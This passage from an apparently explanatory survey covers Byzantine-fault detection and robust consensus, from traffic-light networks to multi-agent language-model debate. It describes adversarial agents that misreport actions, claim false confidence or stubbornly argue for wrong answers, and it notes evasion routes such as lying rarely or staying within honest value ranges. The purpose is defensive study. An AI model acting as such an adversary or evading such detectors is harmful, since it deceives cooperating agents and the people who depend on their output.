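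The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random compromised light as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each figure is an average over networks with 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights compromised.

| Grid and evidence | Inverted readings | Random noise | Fixed signal | Coordinated signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lights, both kinds | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
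| 25 lights, behaviour only | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 25 lights, communication only | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 100 lights, both kinds | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 lights, behaviour only | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 100 lights, communication only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The detector that combined both kinds of evidence worked well only when compromised lights in the larger grid behaved oddly. For inverted or noisy readings in that grid, a simple test for unusual observations did better, with scores of 0.63 and 0.61. The communication evidence was often worse than guessing, making honest lights look more suspicious than compromised ones.

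Murimi also gave the detectors the true share of compromised lights, which wouldn't be available in a real network, and they flagged exactly that share. In the best case, with 10 of 100 lights compromised, the score rose to 0.98, but two or three of the ten flagged lights were still uncompromised. Cutting the links to flagged lights didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse.

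These attacks all corrupt what a traffic light observes or does, so any false messages are an indirect result. If a light controlled its own traffic normally but sent false messages to its neighbours, the behavioural evidence, which is the stronger of the two kinds, would show little sign of it.

### Teams that misreport their actions

Detection is easier when someone can check a message against what happened. *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers teams that play a repeated game against each other. Agents see only their own team's actions, so they rely on supervisors to tell them how the other teams play. Each supervisor keeps a running record of the actions its teams report, and learns about the remaining teams by averaging neighbouring supervisors' estimates.

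A Byzantine team misreports its actions in a fixed share of rounds. Supervisors check reports at random, but the checks sometimes fail an honest report or pass a false one. A supervisor therefore counts each team's failed checks. After a waiting period, it permanently labels a team as Byzantine and stops using its reports if the count divided by the number of rounds exceeds a threshold $f$.

In the main simulation, supervisors checked half of all reports, 5% of checks gave the wrong result, and Byzantine teams lied in half of all rounds. An honest team should therefore fail a check in 2.5% of rounds and a Byzantine team in 25%. The threshold was 10%. If a team's expected failure rate is $p$, the probability that it is on the wrong side of the threshold after $k$ rounds is at most

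$$e^{-kD},\qquad D=f\ln\frac{f}{p}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-p}.$$

After the waiting period of 50 rounds, the chance of a mistake by this bound is at most 3.6% for an honest team and 2.7% for a Byzantine one. But the supervisor applies the threshold again in every later round, and a false alarm is permanent. For the simulated network of three honest and two Byzantine teams, the theorem's bound on the chance of any mistake is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A waiting period of about 105 rounds would reduce the bound to 5%. In the simulation, the two groups' failure rates separated after 50 rounds, which suggests the bound is pessimistic.

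A team can avoid detection by lying less often. With these settings, a team that lies in fewer than a sixth of the rounds has an expected failure rate below the threshold, so the supervisors can't reliably identify it however long they wait.

Zhu and colleagues measured success by how much the honest teams could still gain by changing their strategies on their own, and this gain fell to a small value. The corresponding figure for an earlier method without detection stayed high, but it included the Byzantine teams, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

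The design also assumes that every supervisor is honest. The supervisors average their estimates, so a compromised one could act as a stubborn node among them. The checks work only because a team's actions are observable in principle, whereas a sensor's supervisor would need a way to check a private reading.

### Language models that must agree on a number

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports the closest test of the older theory on language models, with agents that exchange numerical messages. Fifteen honest agents, all running a small Llama model, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent saw the others' latest proposals and made a new one. Some Byzantine agents pushed towards the low end and others towards the high end, to stop the honest agents from agreeing.

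In classical theory, a suitable algorithm can reach agreement among 15 honest agents with up to seven Byzantine ones. The language models often failed with two Byzantine agents. At the standard randomness setting, they agreed in 10% to 70% of trials, depending on the batch and the number of rounds. They failed in some trials even without an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports the same weakness in hundreds of simulations of a similar game, where groups usually stalled instead of settling on a subtly corrupted value.

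Anand and Pappas then filtered the proposals before showing them to each agent, removing as many from the top and from the bottom as there were Byzantine agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed at 100% when the filter removed six proposals from each end, even though zero, two or four agents were Byzantine. On a graph with fewer links, the filter helped little because the honest agents already agreed in most trials.

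These results are weak evidence about steering, because a trial counts as a success if all the honest agents end with the same number, even if an attacker led them to it. The Byzantine agents also didn't know about the filter, and they pushed towards the extreme values that it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the range of the honest agents' values could evade the filter.

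### Answers that have no average

Most questions for language models don't have answers like these. If one agent answers a mathematics problem with 12 and another with 20, their average of 16 is probably wrong even if one of them is right. If the correct answer is 12, then 13 is still wrong despite being close, and a written plan can't be placed on a numerical scale. A filter for such answers has to rank them by something other than distance.

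Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, rank them by quality, as judged by the agent that receives them. Their threat model uses the F-local bound, but it counts two kinds of agent as Byzantine: adversarial ones, which may send anything, and faulty ones, which follow the rules but make mistakes. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. In every round it then

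1. sends its answer to its neighbours and rates theirs in the same way
2. drops up to $F$ of the lowest-rated answers, but only those rated below its own
3. reads the remaining answers with their ratings and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one.

This resembles the loss check for sensors, but uses the model's judgement in place of data. It is more lenient than Li and colleagues' rejection rule, since an agent that receives more than $F$ poor answers from its neighbours keeps some of them. It also needs 91 model calls per question when seven agents talk for six rounds, compared with seven if each answers alone.

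The main tests used seven agents, usually four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, with $F=3$. The adversary sent a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tested CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports. The table shows how often strong agents were right before and after the discussion, and how often the honest agents' final majority vote was right. The ranges cover different communication graphs.

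| Task and strong model | Strong agents, before | Strong agents, after | Final vote, Self-Anchored Consensus | Final vote, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 77–81% | 77–80% | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 71–72% | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| Five commonsense tests, Qwen3-4B | 52–53% | 55–56% | 55–56% | 38–39% |
| AIME 2025 competition, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 67–70% | 77–83% | 0% |
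| HMMT-25 competition, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 93% | 93% | 10% |

The new method avoids the collapse seen in CP-WBFT, which is easy to exploit because an adversary can claim any level of confidence. But cooperation raised the strong agents' accuracy by only a few points on some tasks and lowered it on others. On the HMMT problems, with three adversaries and four strong agents, each strong agent would have done better by ignoring its neighbours.

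The graph conditions carry over to text, but they guarantee less than Lee and colleagues claim. Self-Anchored Consensus drops answers only from the low end, so Lee and colleagues require $(F+1)$-robustness instead of $(2F+1)$-robustness. This ensures that some node can still reach all the others after each agent has dropped $F$ links. They conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to each other, but this doesn't follow, because the remaining paths may run through Byzantine nodes. LeBlanc and colleagues needed $(2F+1)$-robustness for this reason, which would require at least 13 agents when $F=3$.

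The paper also states that every answer an agent keeps has a rating at least as high as its lowest rating for a reliable agent's answer. This holds for reliable agents, but a weak agent that rates its own answer at 0.3 will keep an adversary's answer rated at 0.5 even if it rates all the reliable answers at 0.9. A highly rated answer can also be false. A language model has to read a message to judge it, so an attacker can write an answer designed to persuade it, whereas a sensor tests messages with a fixed formula and readings that the attacker can't alter. The tests didn't include such persuasion, because the adversaries only replayed a weak model's answers. Lee and colleagues list the use of a single type of attack as a limitation.

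### One stubborn speaker

Other researchers do test attackers that argue for a chosen answer. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) gave one participant in a debate a plausible wrong answer, made by slightly changing the correct one. Its instructions were to commit to that answer, support it with brief reasoning and express no doubt. Its messages had the same length limit as everyone else's, so it couldn't gain influence by writing more.

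*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* describes such an attack using the Friedkin–Johnsen model from the social sciences. The model represents an agent's belief as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, so beliefs can be averaged even when the answers can't. In every round, the agent averages its belief with those of its neighbours and then moves part of the way back to its initial belief. The agent's stubbornness, $\theta$, is how far back it moves.

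Suppose a group of honest agents share the same initial belief, and each gives a total weight of $a$ to an attacker that never changes its mind. The attacker's share of their final belief is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,a}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,a}.$$

This is almost the formula for a sensor with a stubborn neighbour, with the initial belief in place of the sensor's data and stubbornness in place of the step size. With $\theta=0.1$ and four honest agents that weight everyone equally, $a$ is 0.2 and the attacker's share is 64%. Honest agents that were initially certain of the right answer would end up favouring the attacker's. With 19 honest agents the share falls to 31%, and with four honest agents and $\theta=0.5$ it falls to 17%.

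In the experiments, a single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over a group. The attacker controlled its agent only through prompts and didn't know the network's structure or the other agents' instructions. The researchers tested fully linked groups and star-shaped ones, with the attacker at the centre or the edge. They report that the model closely matched the agents' behaviour.

They find that a group can be protected by adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, or reducing trust in suspected attackers. Adding agents requires more computation, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree. They therefore propose lowering an agent's weight during the discussion if it seems adversarial, and report that this also works against attackers that adapt to it. Similar weights also protected sensors from crude attacks, until an attacker learned to imitate whatever earned trust.

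*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) questions how well averaging describes these discussions. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model and simpler averaging, no belief can leave the convex hull of the initial beliefs, so neither model can describe a discussion in which language models become more confident in an answer than any of them was at the start. If honest agents leave the hull without an attack, a defence that keeps them inside it may block useful reasoning, and a belief outside it is no longer evidence of an attack.

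Messages can also distort beliefs when no agent is lying. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how a belief changes when one model expresses it in words and another reads it. GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones. In groups of easily swayed agents, lopsided distortions built up from round to round until the group was confident of a wrong conclusion. Agents anchored to their initial beliefs were affected much less. Anchoring also limits a stubborn attacker's influence, but it makes it harder for an agent whose first answer was wrong to learn from neighbours who are right.
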